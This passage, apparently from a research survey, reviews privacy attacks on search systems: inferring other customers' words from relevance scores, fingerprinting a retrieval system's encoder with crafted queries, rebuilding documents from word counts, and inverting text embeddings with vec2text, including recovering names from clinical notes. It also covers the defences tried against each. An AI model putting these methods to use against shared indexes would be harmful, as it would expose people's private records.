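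Counting the documents that contained a word was harder. The researchers recorded scores for words whose frequencies they had set themselves, fitted a curve to those scores, and used it to estimate other words' frequencies from their scores. For words in up to 999 planted files, the average relative error was below 0.5%, or about two files. On two further partitions it was 0.65% and 0.27%. Only about one estimate in ten was exactly right, so this method is better for measuring how widely a company uses an internal code name. For finding one person's record, the simpler test of whether anyone else has the word is more reliable.

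The attack also worked on the other two services. On Orchestrate.io, the researchers found 50 partitions in 12 hours and estimated frequencies with an average error of about 2.2%. On Xen.do, they found only four partitions, and most of their estimates were within one document of the true value. Xen.do was probably the most worrying case for privacy, because a single set of indexes held text from different customers' Gmail, Dropbox and other accounts.

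Hiding the scores did not stop the attack on GitHub, whose website showed only rankings. In this version of the attack, the attacker compares two of their own files, one containing the word being tested and the other a random string. If no one else's files contain the word, the two files tie and the service lists them in a fixed order. Otherwise, the word gets a lower weight and its file can drop to second place. On GitHub, the order changed when the researchers planted the word in the victim's file, though this was a brief check rather than a full set of trials. The same method failed on Orchestrate.io, whose formula gave words different weights depending on their order in the query.

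### What an attacker could guess

The attack can only confirm a guess, so its usefulness depends on how many guesses the attacker must make. Wang and colleagues estimate that testing a million candidate words on one partition would take about a day with one account. In their example, the attacker knows the first six and last four digits of a payment card number, which leaves a million possibilities for the middle digits.

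The paper's own figures imply a longer time than its one-day estimate. It reports that GitHub allowed 5,000 requests an hour, which is 120,000 guesses a day from one account, so a million guesses would take more than eight days. They would take 23 days at the pace used in the experiments, which was one query every two seconds. The one-day estimate is about right for card numbers if the attacker uses the check digit in every card number, which rules out nine candidates in ten. An attacker could also divide the guesses among several accounts, which were free on GitHub.

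The attack can't recover many kinds of secrets. Search engines often split text at hyphens, so a US social security number written with hyphens becomes three short numbers, each of which probably already appears in someone else's file. In the false-alarm tests, random strings of four or five characters were nearly always present on GitHub. The false-alarm rate was still fairly high at eight characters, fell below 0.5% at nine, and reached zero at eleven. Strings of digits caused more false alarms than strings of letters. A long cryptographic key is rare enough to avoid false alarms, but it has too many possible values to guess, and the attack can't test part of a word at a time.

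Even a correct guess doesn't reveal whose document contains the word. An attacker who learned that "beekeeper" and "Ostley" were both in a partition would not know whether the same note contained both. Phrase searches might remove this protection. Büttcher and Clarke argued that if a service ranks results for phrases of any length, an attacker who knows the start of a sentence can try every possible next word, keep the one that occurs, and repeat until they have reconstructed a whole file. They didn't test this, and Wang and colleagues did not find a way to make phrase searches more effective than single words.

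### Taking frequencies from public text

One remedy is to compute the statistics separately for each user, from only the files that the user may read. Büttcher and Clarke built a search engine that does this and tested it on 528,155 documents. When a user had permission to read everything, queries took 54% to 74% longer than with filtering the results afterwards. When the user could read only a few files, their method was faster because the engine had fewer documents to score. They also describe an optimisation that removes nearly all of the extra time. Wang and colleagues consider the approach unsuitable for large shared services because every partition would have to store access permissions.

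A separate index for each customer also prevents the leak, but it can be expensive, and a customer with few documents may have too little text for good frequency estimates.

Wang and colleagues prefer to take document frequencies from public text, so that a word's weight does not depend on what other customers store. They compared the searched collection's own frequencies with frequencies from the Enron emails, a large public collection. The test used about 530,000 documents and 150 queries for which human judges had already marked the relevant documents. Mean average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality, was 0.17 with both sources. Under BM25, the share of relevant documents among the first five results fell from 44% to 43%. Searches took about 1% longer. A frequency table for the whole of English Wikipedia would need only about 250 megabytes.

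These results are encouraging, but they come from one collection of English prose and a basic engine whose rankings were already poor. A well-tuned engine might lose more. A hospital could take its frequencies from published medical articles, which would give "lithium" a sensible weight, but local names such as "Ostley" would be missing and need a default value. BM25 scores also depend on the number of documents and their average length, so the operator would have to take those from public data too.

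### What the services have changed

Wang and colleagues reported the leak to all three services. Xen.do stopped returning scores, which makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent the version that uses rankings. Orchestrate.io's parent company announced it would close the service in March 2017. GitHub passed the report to Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch. Elastic suggested using separate indexes for small deployments, switching off ranking where customers didn't need it, or keeping sensitive words in fields that don't affect the ranking.

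Elasticsearch still computes scores in the same way. Elastic's *Security limitations* explains that the statistics behind relevance scores ignore restrictions on which documents a user may read, and warns that a restricted user could "count how many inaccessible documents contain a given term". A preview of the page that Elastic prepared in August 2026 has the same wording. Elastic's *Limitations*, a manual for a version earlier than the one Wang and colleagues tested, already explained that scores ignored these restrictions, so customers could have known about the cause before anyone demonstrated the attack.

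Elastic has fixed other leaks caused by programming errors. Before versions 6.8.13 and 7.9.2, certain complex searches could disclose that a hidden document existed, according to Vulners' *CVE-2020-7020*, a copy of the public vulnerability record. Vulners lists three similar flaws from 2021. An update removes such errors, but the frequency leak is part of how the engine ranks documents, so each operator has to decide whether customers who don't trust one another should share an index.

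GitHub has since replaced Elasticsearch for code search on its website. GitHub (2023) says it built the new engine from scratch because general-purpose products were slow and expensive for code. The engine adds the user's permissions to each query and checks them again before returning results. These checks control which files a user sees, but don't by themselves protect the scores. One of the Elasticsearch set-ups where Wang and colleagues found the leak also filtered by permission inside the query. GitHub doesn't give the new engine's scoring formula in its description, so it's unclear how the change affected the leak.

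GitHub's new search became generally available in May 2023, according to InfoQ's *GitHub new search released* (2023), but it may not cover the interface that Wang and colleagues attacked, which handles automated queries from other programs. In *Searching code*, GitHub tells programmers to keep using the older query syntax for that interface. The limits are stricter than in October 2019, when GitHub allowed 30 searches a minute. GitHub now requires a login for code search and allows nine or ten requests a minute, according to its *REST API endpoints for search*. At ten a minute, a million guesses would take one account about ten weeks. The scores may also have changed. In 2019, GitHub described the score as a computed measure of relevance, but the sample response in the current documentation gives a score of exactly 1. This may mean that the interface no longer returns useful scores, but only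 a new test could confirm that.

### Dense retrieval and the frequency leak

A plain embedding score doesn't have this leak. If q is the query's embedding and d is the document's, the cosine score is

score = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The formula uses neither document frequencies nor the total number of documents, so if another customer adds a thousand notes about beekeepers, the score of the attacker's own note does not change.

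This advantage disappears if the system adds a BM25 score to the embedding score, as many now do. An index like Dai and Callan's, which stores learned word weights and ranks with BM25, has the same leak. A purely dense service can also leak information if it picks the ten nearest documents from all customers and then removes those the user may not see. A user who receives four results instead of ten can infer that other customers hold six documents closer to the query than the user's next-best one. The service can avoid this by applying permissions before it chooses the ten.

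### Identifying the encoder from search results

Knowing which encoder a dense search system uses helps an attacker invert its embeddings, because most inversion attacks need access to the encoder or to examples of its output. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) showed that search results can reveal which encoder a system uses, even when the system displays no scores and returns documents in no particular order.

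The attacker has a copy of the document collection and a list of possible encoders that includes the right one. The attacker runs the same query on the target system and on private copies of the collection, one for each candidate encoder. If the target returns documents 1, 2 and 3, a candidate that returns 1, 2 and 4 can't be the right encoder, provided the two systems are otherwise the same. The attacker repeats this with new queries until one candidate remains.

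The researchers tried this with 13 freely available encoders, whose embeddings had between 384 and 2,560 numbers. Six were from the E5 family, five were from the Sentence-BERT family, and the other two were gtr-t5-base and Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Each was the target in turn. One collection contained about 7,400 web passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft test set, and a language model wrote a question for each passage.

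When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of the 7,433 questions (17%) were each enough to tell all the encoders apart. With five documents, the number rose to 4,547 (61%), because a longer list gives the encoders more chances to differ. These percentages are the share of questions that are enough on their own, not the attacker's success rate. An attacker who chose questions at random usually needed only a few to find the right encoder.

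Odd queries worked even better. Raelijohn and colleagues wrote 11 random strings of letters, 11 instructions such as "Short answer only", and 11 questions about the system itself, such as who had developed it. All 33 distinguished every encoder from the others. No passage in the collection is a good answer to a random string, so which passages an encoder ranks nearest depends heavily on its own peculiarities.

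Many systems pass their first results to a reranker, a second model that reads the query and each document together and chooses the best documents. When the target used a reranker but the attacker's copies did not, the number of successful questions rose from 1,249 to 1,860 for three results. Among the odd queries, 9 of the 11 random strings, 7 of the instructions and all 11 questions about the system still worked.

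The reranker results are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers counted a query as successful if the target's results differed from those of every wrong encoder. But a reranker also changes the results of the right encoder, so an attacker whose private copy had no reranker might see a mismatch and wrongly eliminate the right encoder too.

The same problem would arise if the attacker's copy of the collection were slightly out of date, or if the target split its documents into chunks of a different length. Raelijohn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the effect of chunk length or try the attack on commercial encoders such as those from OpenAI and Google.

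### Similarity thresholds and hidden passages

As a defence, the researchers made the system discard any document whose similarity to the query fell below a threshold. The table gives the number of queries that still separated all 13 encoders when the system returned up to three documents. The last three columns show each threshold's effect on ordinary searches, measured for three of the encoders as the share of relevant passages that appeared in the first 1,000 results.

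| Threshold | Generated questions that worked (of 7,433) | Odd queries that worked (of 33) | e5-large-v2 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,249 | 33 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 54.2% |
| 0.25 | 1,247 | 30 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 54.2% |
| 0.50 | 580 | 0 | 97.8% | 93.2% | 14.6% |
| 0.60 | 194 | 0 | 97.8% | 81.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 | 97.8% | 39.4% | 0.1% |

A threshold of 0.50 stopped all the odd queries, since no document in the collection was similar enough to them under every encoder. Ordinary questions were harder to block. A threshold of 0.75 stopped all but eight of them, but it also made LaBSE useless for search and removed more than half of the relevant results from all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

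The encoder e5-large-v2 seems to avoid this trade-off, but the threshold probably gives it little protection, because at 0.75 it still returned an average of 998.6 documents out of a possible 1,000. The table counts a query as a success only if it separates all 13 encoders. Two encoders that both return an empty list look identical, which lowers the count even if a third encoder is still easy to recognise.

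The researchers also tested AnythingLLM, an open-source program that answers questions from a user's documents. They installed it themselves with three encoders, so they did not test a service run by someone else. All 33 of the odd queries distinguished the three encoders, with or without a reranker, though telling three encoders apart is much easier than telling 13 apart. The language model usually refused to answer the random strings, but the program still retrieved and displayed passages, which were all the attacker needed.

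Raelijohn and colleagues suggest two defenses but tested neither. Hiding the retrieved passages would remove the evidence the attack relies on, but users could no longer check where an answer came from. Mixing random documents into the results might make the answers worse.

The attack only identifies the encoder, so an attacker who wants to recover anyone's words must still obtain some embeddings and try to invert them. Raelijohn and colleagues are mainly concerned about people who type queries, such as pupils who mention a relative's illness when asking a homework question, because their method assumes that the documents are already public. Hospital notes aren't public, so an outsider couldn't use them to build the private copies needed for the comparison. A customer of a shared search service might manage it by uploading their own documents and searching only those, since they would then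 know the whole collection.

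## Experiments that rebuild documents from word counts

An attacker who steals a word index can immediately read the names, drugs and diagnoses in it. But pure word counts don't record word order, so they don't show, for example, whether the patient or the patient's mother had cancer. Several experiments have tested how much of the order an attacker can restore.

### Indexes that keep the order

Many real search systems store word order, so a thief doesn't have to reconstruct it. Elasticsearch and Lucene, the open-source library inside it, record the position of every word in an ordinary text field by default. For the beekeeper's note, such an index lists "patient" at positions 2 and 20, "takes" at 21, "lithium" at 22, "for" at 23, "bipolar" at 24 and "disorder" at 25. A thief who sorts the entries by position gets the note back without its capitals and punctuation, and perhaps without some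 word endings if the engine shortens "takes" to "take". If the engine discards common words, Lucene normally leaves gaps in the numbering, so the thief can see where words are missing.

Elasticsearch also keeps a copy of each original document by default, so that it can display it in the results. Unless the operator has changed these settings, a stolen Elasticsearch index contains the full text both as a copy and as numbered words.

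A search index may still hold only counts if its operator switches off positions to save space, and a hospital or library may publish counts because it can't publish the text. Fillmore, Goldberg and Zhu (2008), in *Document Recovery from Bag-of-Word Indices*, point out a less obvious source, the model files of some text classifiers. These classifiers compare a new document with examples from their training data, so the model file includes those examples as word vectors. Two popular programs of the time, SVMlight and LIBSVM, wrote them in a readable format. A company that gave customers such a classifier also gave them the word lists of some of its training documents.

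### Learning word order from counts

Ten different words can stand in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. Repeated words reduce the number, because swapping two copies of "pain" changes nothing. The beekeeper's note has 25 words, including "the" three times and three other words twice each, so the number of orders is

25! / (3! × 2! × 2! × 2!) ≈ 3 × 10²³

Nearly all of these orderings are gibberish. A language model estimates how likely each word is to follow the words before it, so an attacker can use one to look for the most likely order. The model will give "The patient takes lithium" a much higher probability than "lithium takes the patient".

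The attacker can train the language model on public text, but the stolen counts also contain some information about order. Zhu, Goldberg and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Bigrams from Unigrams*, demonstrate this with a language of two words, A and B, in which every document is three words long. Three unknown probabilities describe how people write in this language: r, that a document starts with A; p, that another A follows an A; and q, that another B follows a B. Suppose a large collection of word counts shows that 20.25% of documents contain three As, 37.25% contain two As and a B, and 18.75% contain three Bs. Then:

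- three As: r p² = 0.2025
- two As and a B: r p (1 − p) for the order AAB, r (1 − p)(1 − q) for ABA and (1 − r)(1 − q) p for BAA add up to 0.3725
- three Bs: (1 − r) q² = 0.1875

The only valid solution is r = 0.25, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, so the counts alone reveal which word tends to follow which. This doesn't always work. If the true values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, two other sets of values fit the counts equally well.

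For real vocabularies, Zhu and colleagues used a method that improves a guess in rounds:

1. Guess how likely each word is to follow each other word, for example from how often the two occur in the same document.
2. Go through the possible orders of each document's words, or a random sample if there are too many, and give more weight to the orders that the current guess makes likelier.
3. Count the word pairs in these weighted orders, use the counts as the new guess, and repeat.

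Researchers tried to rebuild utterances in telephone conversations from their word counts, using a vocabulary of 500 words. Their best model exactly rebuilt 31.5% of the utterances longer than one word. In one case, the first guess was "but was he because only always", and the improved model produced the correct "but only because he was always".

Most of that success came from the best model's initial guess, which alone rebuilt 30.9%. The gain from the later rounds was not statistically significant. Those rounds helped much more when the initial guess used only the overall frequency of each word, raising exact recovery from 11.1% to 26.8%.

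The utterances averaged fewer than four words, and four different words have only 24 possible orders, so these percentages are weak evidence about longer texts such as clinical notes. For weather forecasts of about 21 words, the researchers measured only how well the model predicted the next word. It was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 78 equally likely words, compared with about 10 for a model trained on ordered forecasts. Even so, a thief with no outside text can learn something about how the people in a collection write, and can then combine it with a general language model.

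### Rebuilding medical texts

Fillmore and colleagues gave the attacker much more outside knowledge, in the form of Google's counts of word sequences up to five words long, taken from about a trillion words of web text. Their program builds a document one word at a time. It scores each unfinished version by how common its word sequences are on the web, estimates how well the remaining words could fit, and keeps the most promising versions. When the web counts don't include a five-word sequence, the program uses a shorter one and lowers the score.

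The researchers collected 20 each of medical case studies, declassified CIA papers, Enron emails, company reports and telephone transcripts. The medical texts were teaching cases from the University of Michigan, not real patients' records. The researchers took passages of different lengths from each document and turned them into four kinds of index. The first held full word counts, and the second left out common words such as "the". The third recorded only whether a word was present. The fourth counted pairs of neighbouring words, which preserves some word order.

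The table shows the results for medical text as BLEU scores, which measure how much the word sequences in the recovered text overlap with those in the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Sentences | Full counts | Common words removed | Presence only | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
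| 20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

Medical texts and company reports were the two easiest kinds to recover from full counts at every length. For single sentences, scores ranged from 0.37 for the CIA papers to 0.58 for the medical texts. Scores for the telephone transcripts fell furthest, to 0.12 at twenty sentences. Fillmore and colleagues suggest that the web counts are a better guide to medical and business writing than to conversation because such writing is closer to ordinary web text.

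The last row needs careful reading because the medical cases averaged only eight sentences and about 150 words. When a document was too short, the researchers used all of it, so most of the "twenty-sentence" medical texts were whole documents of ordinary length. This explains why the scores hardly change between ten and twenty sentences. It also makes the row more relevant to hospitals, whose notes are often about that long.

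Removing common words made recovery harder partly because it hid the length of the text. When the researchers supplied the true length, the score for one medical sentence rose from 0.34 to 0.40 with common words removed, and from 0.40 to 0.56 with the presence-only index, almost as high as with full counts. Hiding how often each word occurs therefore adds little protection for a single sentence if the index also stores the document's length, which BM25 ranking requires.

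Short texts are easier to rebuild from word counts than long ones, and search systems create many of them. An email engine may index the subject line separately from the message, and a system that retrieves text for a chatbot cuts documents into chunks. Each piece has its own small bag of words, which has far fewer possible orders than the whole document.

Pairs of adjacent words reveal much of a document's word order because each pair's second word is the first word of the next pair. Some engines can store these pairs to speed up searches for phrases. In the beekeeper's note, ignoring punctuation, "lithium" is the only word that follows "takes", and "for" is the only word that follows "lithium". Links like these reduce the 3 × 10²³ possible orders to six. All six contain "a beekeeper from Ostley came in with chest pain" and end with "the patient takes lithium for bipolar disorder". They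 differ mainly in how they connect the bee sting to the rest of the note.

### What a wrong order changes

One of the medical sentences in the experiment was "He was not wearing a helmet and was seen unconscious when paramedics arrived." From the full counts, the program produced:

> He was unconscious when paramedics arrived and was seen not wearing a helmet.

Every word is right and the order is wrong, but a reader learns almost the same facts. After the researchers removed the common words, the program produced something much more misleading:

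> He was seen wearing a helmet was not unconscious when paramedics arrived.

Now both facts are false. BLEU barely registers the difference. It combines the shares p₁ to p₄ of the recovered text's one-word, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that also occur in the original:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Counting the full stop as a word, the first version matches 14/14 of the single words, 9/13 of the two-word sequences, 5/12 of the three-word sequences and 2/11 of the four-word sequences, and scores about 0.48. The second matches 13/13, 9/12, 4/11 and 2/10, and scores about 0.45 after a small penalty for being one word short. A reconstruction can therefore have a BLEU score near 0.5 whether it preserves the original meaning or reverses it.

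Most of the privacy risk usually comes from the words themselves. "Helmet", "unconscious" and "paramedics" suggest an accident in any order. Word order matters most for denials and for who did what. For example, an attacker who wrongly rebuilds a note that says "no history of alcohol abuse" may become more confident that the patient has such a history, which can hurt the patient as much as a true disclosure.

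Software can also draw conclusions from word counts without knowing the word order. In *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, Hessel and Schofield (2021) simulated a data owner who releases only bags of words for three sensitive classification tasks. Classifiers given these bags were only slightly less accurate than those given the full text. They present this as good news for researchers who can't obtain full texts for legal or ethical reasons, but an attacker who wants to sort people by a sensitive trait may also lose little accuracy by having only the counts.

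### Attempts with neural language models

Modern language models have had limited success in direct tests, even though they are much newer than the search method from 2008. Du, Ackerschewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing Shuffled Text*, fine-tuned a large language model to restore altered texts to their original form. They describe the results as mixed and, on the whole, not very successful. Their concern was copyright. Libraries would like to publish derived text formats, which are altered versions of protected books that researchers can analyse but nobody can read as books. Du and colleagues see failed reconstruction as a reason for scholars to publish more of this data.

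Two of the researchers, Keli Du and Christof Schöch, presented a follow-up, "Why Reconstructing Scrambled Texts Fails", in May 2026. It is listed in the programme on *Leveraging Derived Text Formats to Unlock Copyrighted Collections for Open Science* (2026), a workshop page from TCDH, the digital humanities centre in Trier. The organisers propose derived text formats for texts under privacy restrictions as well as copyright. These two purposes need different tests, because a scrambled medical note can still contain the patient's village and diagnosis, even though a scrambled novel is a poor substitute for the original. *Derived Text Formats*, a page from the German research-data consortium Text+, also mentions studies of how well various formats work for identifying authors, so a format that protects a book's wording may still expose the writer of an anonymous text.

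*Language Re-generation* (Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures. It studies how language models handle word order, not privacy, but one of its tasks closely resembles reconstruction from counts. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to reorder sentences after randomly shuffling all the word fragments that GPT-2 reads in each one. They trained it on 100,000 pairs of shuffled and original sentences and tested it on 1,000.

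The model exactly restored 23% of sentences from conversations, which averaged about 12 words, and reached a BLEU score of 0.42. For sentences from books, which averaged about 47 words, it exactly restored 1% and scored 0.04. When the researchers shuffled words only within groups of three, exact recovery rose from 17% for short sentences to 25% for longer ones, and BLEU rose from 0.40 to 0.68. Longer sentences are therefore harder to rebuild when the attacker doesn't know where any word stood, but they can be easier when rough positions survive. An operator who blurs word positions in an index instead of deleting them may get little protection.

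Length doesn't fully explain the sharp drop in BLEU score on book sentences. The five-sentence medical passages in Fillmore and colleagues' experiment were mostly longer than 47 words, yet their program scored 0.34 on them. The two experiments may compute BLEU slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.34 and 0.04.

Text type may contribute, because Mohammadi and colleagues compared spoken sentences with sentences from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. Fillmore and colleagues controlled for this by taking passages of different lengths from the same documents, and longer passages scored lower for every kind of document. Scores also differed greatly between kinds of document at the same length.

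Method probably matters most. Mohammadi and colleagues started with a model trained only on shuffled English because they wanted to know what it could learn from the task itself. A real attacker would start with a model already well trained on normal English. The 2008 program had a large advantage because it used data on how often word sequences occur across the web.

The 2008 program also couldn't invent content, because when given full counts it had to use each word exactly as often as the counts required. GPT-2 could write anything, and early in training one model turned a passage about a man named Reggie into one about "Steve", even though it was working on the easier task, in which words move only within groups of three. On fully shuffled book sentences, the trained model often wrote fairly fluent English that didn't match the original. An attacker could avoid invented names by letting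 a language model choose only from the words left in the bag, as the older program did.

These results suggest that attackers can often recover most of a short sentence from word counts alone, but that the exact wording of a whole page is much harder to recover. Neural models did poorly, but attackers might do better, because GPT-2 is far weaker than current models and Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately held back its knowledge of English.

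### Learned word weights

Fillmore and colleagues left TF-IDF weights for future work, but plain TF-IDF adds no real protection when a thief has the whole index. The thief can count how many notes contain each word, calculate the word's inverse document frequency, and divide the word's weight by it to get the word count. "Pain" has a weight of 1.40 in the beekeeper's note and an inverse document frequency of 0.70, so it occurs twice. Only words that occur in every note, such as "the", disappear, because their weight is always zero.

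Learned weights, however, don't convert back into counts, so an index like Dai and Callan's is closest to the presence-only index, which was harder to turn back into sentences.

SPLADE makes reconstruction even harder by adding words that are not in the text. Every experiment with counts described above gave the attacker only words from the text. With a SPLADE index, the attacker would also have to decide which words to leave out. If the model has added "allergy" to the beekeeper's note, a program that must use every word will write a false sentence. A thief who only reads the list may conclude from the added word that the patient has an allergy.

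Learned weights could reveal something about word order, which counts don't. "The patient takes lithium, the mother does not" and "The mother takes lithium, the patient does not" have identical counts, but BERT reads words in context, so it may give them different weights. A thief with a copy of the model could write out several plausible versions of a note, run each through the model, and keep the version whose weights come closest to the stolen ones. Rounding the weights to whole numbers, as Dai and Callan do, would blur the differences. Fillmore, Zhu and Mohammadi and their colleagues didn't test learned weights, so their scores don't establish whether the extra information about order would help a thief more than the added and missing words would hinder them.

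## Experiments that recover text from embeddings

Unlike a stolen word index, stolen embeddings are unreadable until someone inverts them. In 2020 researchers could recover about half the words behind an embedding, and by 2023 they could often recover a short text exactly. Later experiments tested when recovery fails and how little access to the encoder an attacker needs.

### Recovering words without their order

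Song and Raghunathan tried to recover the set of words in a sentence from its embedding. Their black-box attacker embedded 200,000 sentences from books and trained a second network to predict from each embedding which words the sentence contained. They then tested the network on embeddings of 100,000 other sentences from books.

One version of the network made a separate yes-or-no decision about every word in the vocabulary. On BERT embeddings, 90% of the words it named were in the sentence, but it found only 37% of the sentence's words. Another version chose words one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. It found 59% of the words, and 60% of those it named were right. At those rates, the 20 different words in the beekeeper's note would yield about 12 correct words mixed with 8 wrong ones. An attacker who wants to know whether a patient takes lithium might prefer the first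 version because the words it names are more often right, even though it misses more words.

The attacker doesn't need to train on the same kind of text as the stolen text. When the researchers trained the second version on Wikipedia instead of books, both of its BERT figures fell only to about 55%. Knowing all of the encoder's parameters didn't help much. A direct search for words whose embedding would match the target recovered under 1% of the words for BERT. Song and Raghunathan suggest that the search found synonyms and related words instead, because BERT's final layer is so abstract. When they first converted the embedding into an estimate of the simple word vectors at the bottom of the network, they recovered 49% of the words, still fewer than the attacker who could only submit text.

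These percentages treat all words alike, so recovering "the" counts for as much as recovering "lithium".

### Fluent sentences

Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, trained a language model to write a whole sentence from its embedding. Their attack, called GEIA, produces readable sentences similar in meaning to the originals. It writes each sentence once and doesn't check it against the embedding.

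*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) tested a model of this type on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so these passages were slightly shorter than the beekeeper's note. The model recovered no passage exactly, and its BLEU score was only 0.01. Although it wrote full sentences, it did not recover more of the original words than Song and Raghunathan's method. On a combined measure of how many of the right words each found, it scored 47 out of 100 and their method scored 51. A thief could also easily mistake a fluent but wrong sentence for the real one.

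### How vec2text works

Morris and colleagues' own attack, vec2text, uses the encoder to check each guess. It needs two trained networks, one to write a first guess and another to correct it:

1. The first network reads the stolen embedding and writes a guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the same encoder that produced the stolen embedding.
3. The attacker subtracts the guess's embedding from the stolen one. The difference indicates how the guess is wrong.
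4. The second network reads both embeddings, their difference and the guessed text, and writes a corrected text.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, up to 50 times in the main experiments. In the strongest version, the attacker keeps eight candidate texts in each round, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

One example comes from a Wikipedia article on the German glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. The cosine similarity between its embedding and the target was 0.85. The second guess had the right month and year but the wrong day and an invented town, "Egeland", and its similarity was 0.99. The third had the right date and place, and the fourth restored a missing comma and matched the original exactly, with a similarity of 1.00.

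If the similarity is exactly 1, the recovered text is almost certainly right, because different texts very rarely have the same embedding. A thief who can use the encoder can check the result without contacting anyone, unlike the reporters who traced Thelma Arnold. The second guess in the example shows that a text with a similarity of 0.99 can still contain a wrong date and town.

Checking guesses against the encoder accounts for most of the attack's success. In one comparison, 50 rounds of correction exactly recovered 52% of texts when the correcting network received the embedding of its latest guess, and 4.2% when it didn't. Starting from random tokens instead of the first network's guess gave almost the same results.

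### The 92% result and the clinical notes

Morris and colleagues trained vec2text on five million Wikipedia passages and their embeddings from GTR-base, a freely available encoder. On 32-token passages from the same source, the strongest version recovered 92% exactly and had a BLEU score of 0.97. With 50 rounds of correction but only one candidate per round, vec2text recovered 41% exactly.

They also attacked text-embedding-ada-002, then a leading commercial encoder from OpenAI. The attack exactly recovered 61% of web passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens. The training data was cheap to gather, since embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each cost about $35 at 2023 prices.

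*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* includes a test closer to a hospital's search index, using MIMIC-III, a research database of clinical notes. The published notes contain no real names, so the researchers used a version with invented names. They cut each note to 32 tokens, kept only extracts with at least one name, and embedded them with GTR-base. Vec2text recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names. Without its correction steps, it recovered only 11% of full names.

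The attack recovered 26% of the extracts exactly, so most of the recovered texts that revealed a patient's name also contained mistakes. One changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson" but still included the detail that an infant was on a breathing tube. The attack was most accurate on general words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and least accurate on detailed descriptions such as "hypoxic".

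This is the strongest evidence here that embeddings of medical text can identify patients, but the test was easier than a real theft because the researchers shortened the notes before embedding them. A hospital would more often embed a whole note or a long chunk of it, so the name would be a much smaller part of what the embedding represents.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems* (Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues, 2024) found two mistakes in the original experiment. The code left out the last layer of GTR-base, so the experiment tested the attack on slightly different embeddings from those a search system would use. Also, 50.7% of the passages in the test data were in the training data, which could have inflated the results.

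Neither mistake made much difference. On passages that were not in the training data, the original model still recovered 92.2% exactly, compared with 94.4% when the overlap remained. Zhuang and colleagues also retrained the attack on the correct embeddings, for half as long, and recovered 90.1%.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) used the models that Morris and colleagues had released instead of training new ones. They exactly recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages.

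Other results replicated less well. Morris and colleagues had trained separate models to recover short and long texts from OpenAI embeddings, but released only the one for texts of up to 128 tokens. When Seputis and Langerak used it on 32-token passages, it recovered 4.8% of them exactly instead of 61%. They found that each model works best on texts about as long as those in its training data, so an attacker may need to know roughly how long the stolen texts are, or train several models.

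The attack was also weaker on some unfamiliar kinds of text. For biomedical passages of about 127 tokens, Seputis and Langerak measured a BLEU score of 0.09, compared with 0.23 in the original study. They suspect that Morris and colleagues used other versions of the model in some tests and note that some of the original samples had only 90 texts.

### Choices that help or hinder inversion

Zhuang and colleagues then trained vec2text against several encoders that differed in one design choice at a time. Most were versions of DPR, a search encoder based on BERT. The table shows each encoder's search accuracy (the share of questions for which one of the first ten results contained the answer) and the share of 32-token passages that vec2text recovered exactly.

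| Encoder | Search accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| DPR, opening marker, dot product | 74.8% | 43.0% |
| DPR, opening marker, cosine | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| DPR, average of all tokens, cosine | 74.5% | 57.9% |
| SimLM, opening marker, dot product | 75.0% | 63.1% |
| DPR (first row), cut from 768 to 256 numbers | 73.1% | 5.9% |
| DPR (first row), compressed to one byte per number | 74.9% | 0.0% |

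An encoder can build an embedding by averaging the vectors of all the tokens, or by using only the vector of a special marker placed at the start of the text. Averaging made inversion easier without improving search. Zhuang and colleagues suspect this is because averaging puts information from every token directly into the embedding.

SimLM leaked more because its training method is close to training an encoder to be invertible. During training, a second, weaker network fills in missing parts of the text with the help of the embedding, so the encoder learns to store as much of the text in the embedding as it can.

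Poor search accuracy doesn't imply better privacy. A BERT model with averaging, not trained for search, had a search accuracy of only 28%, but vec2text still recovered 52% of passages exactly from its embeddings.

The compression in the last row stopped the attack and left search accuracy unchanged, but it may not protect the text. The compressed embedding still takes up 768 bytes, several times as much as a 32-token passage. Vec2text may have failed because it handles rounded numbers poorly, and another method might still recover the text. Seputis and Langerak also found that rounding each number to eight bits weakened the attack, lowering the BLEU score on one collection from 0.59 to 0.19. They didn't retrain the attack on rounded embeddings, which a determined attacker would do.

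### Newer commercial encoders

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and used GTR-base for comparison. This required only a few small changes to the published code. Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

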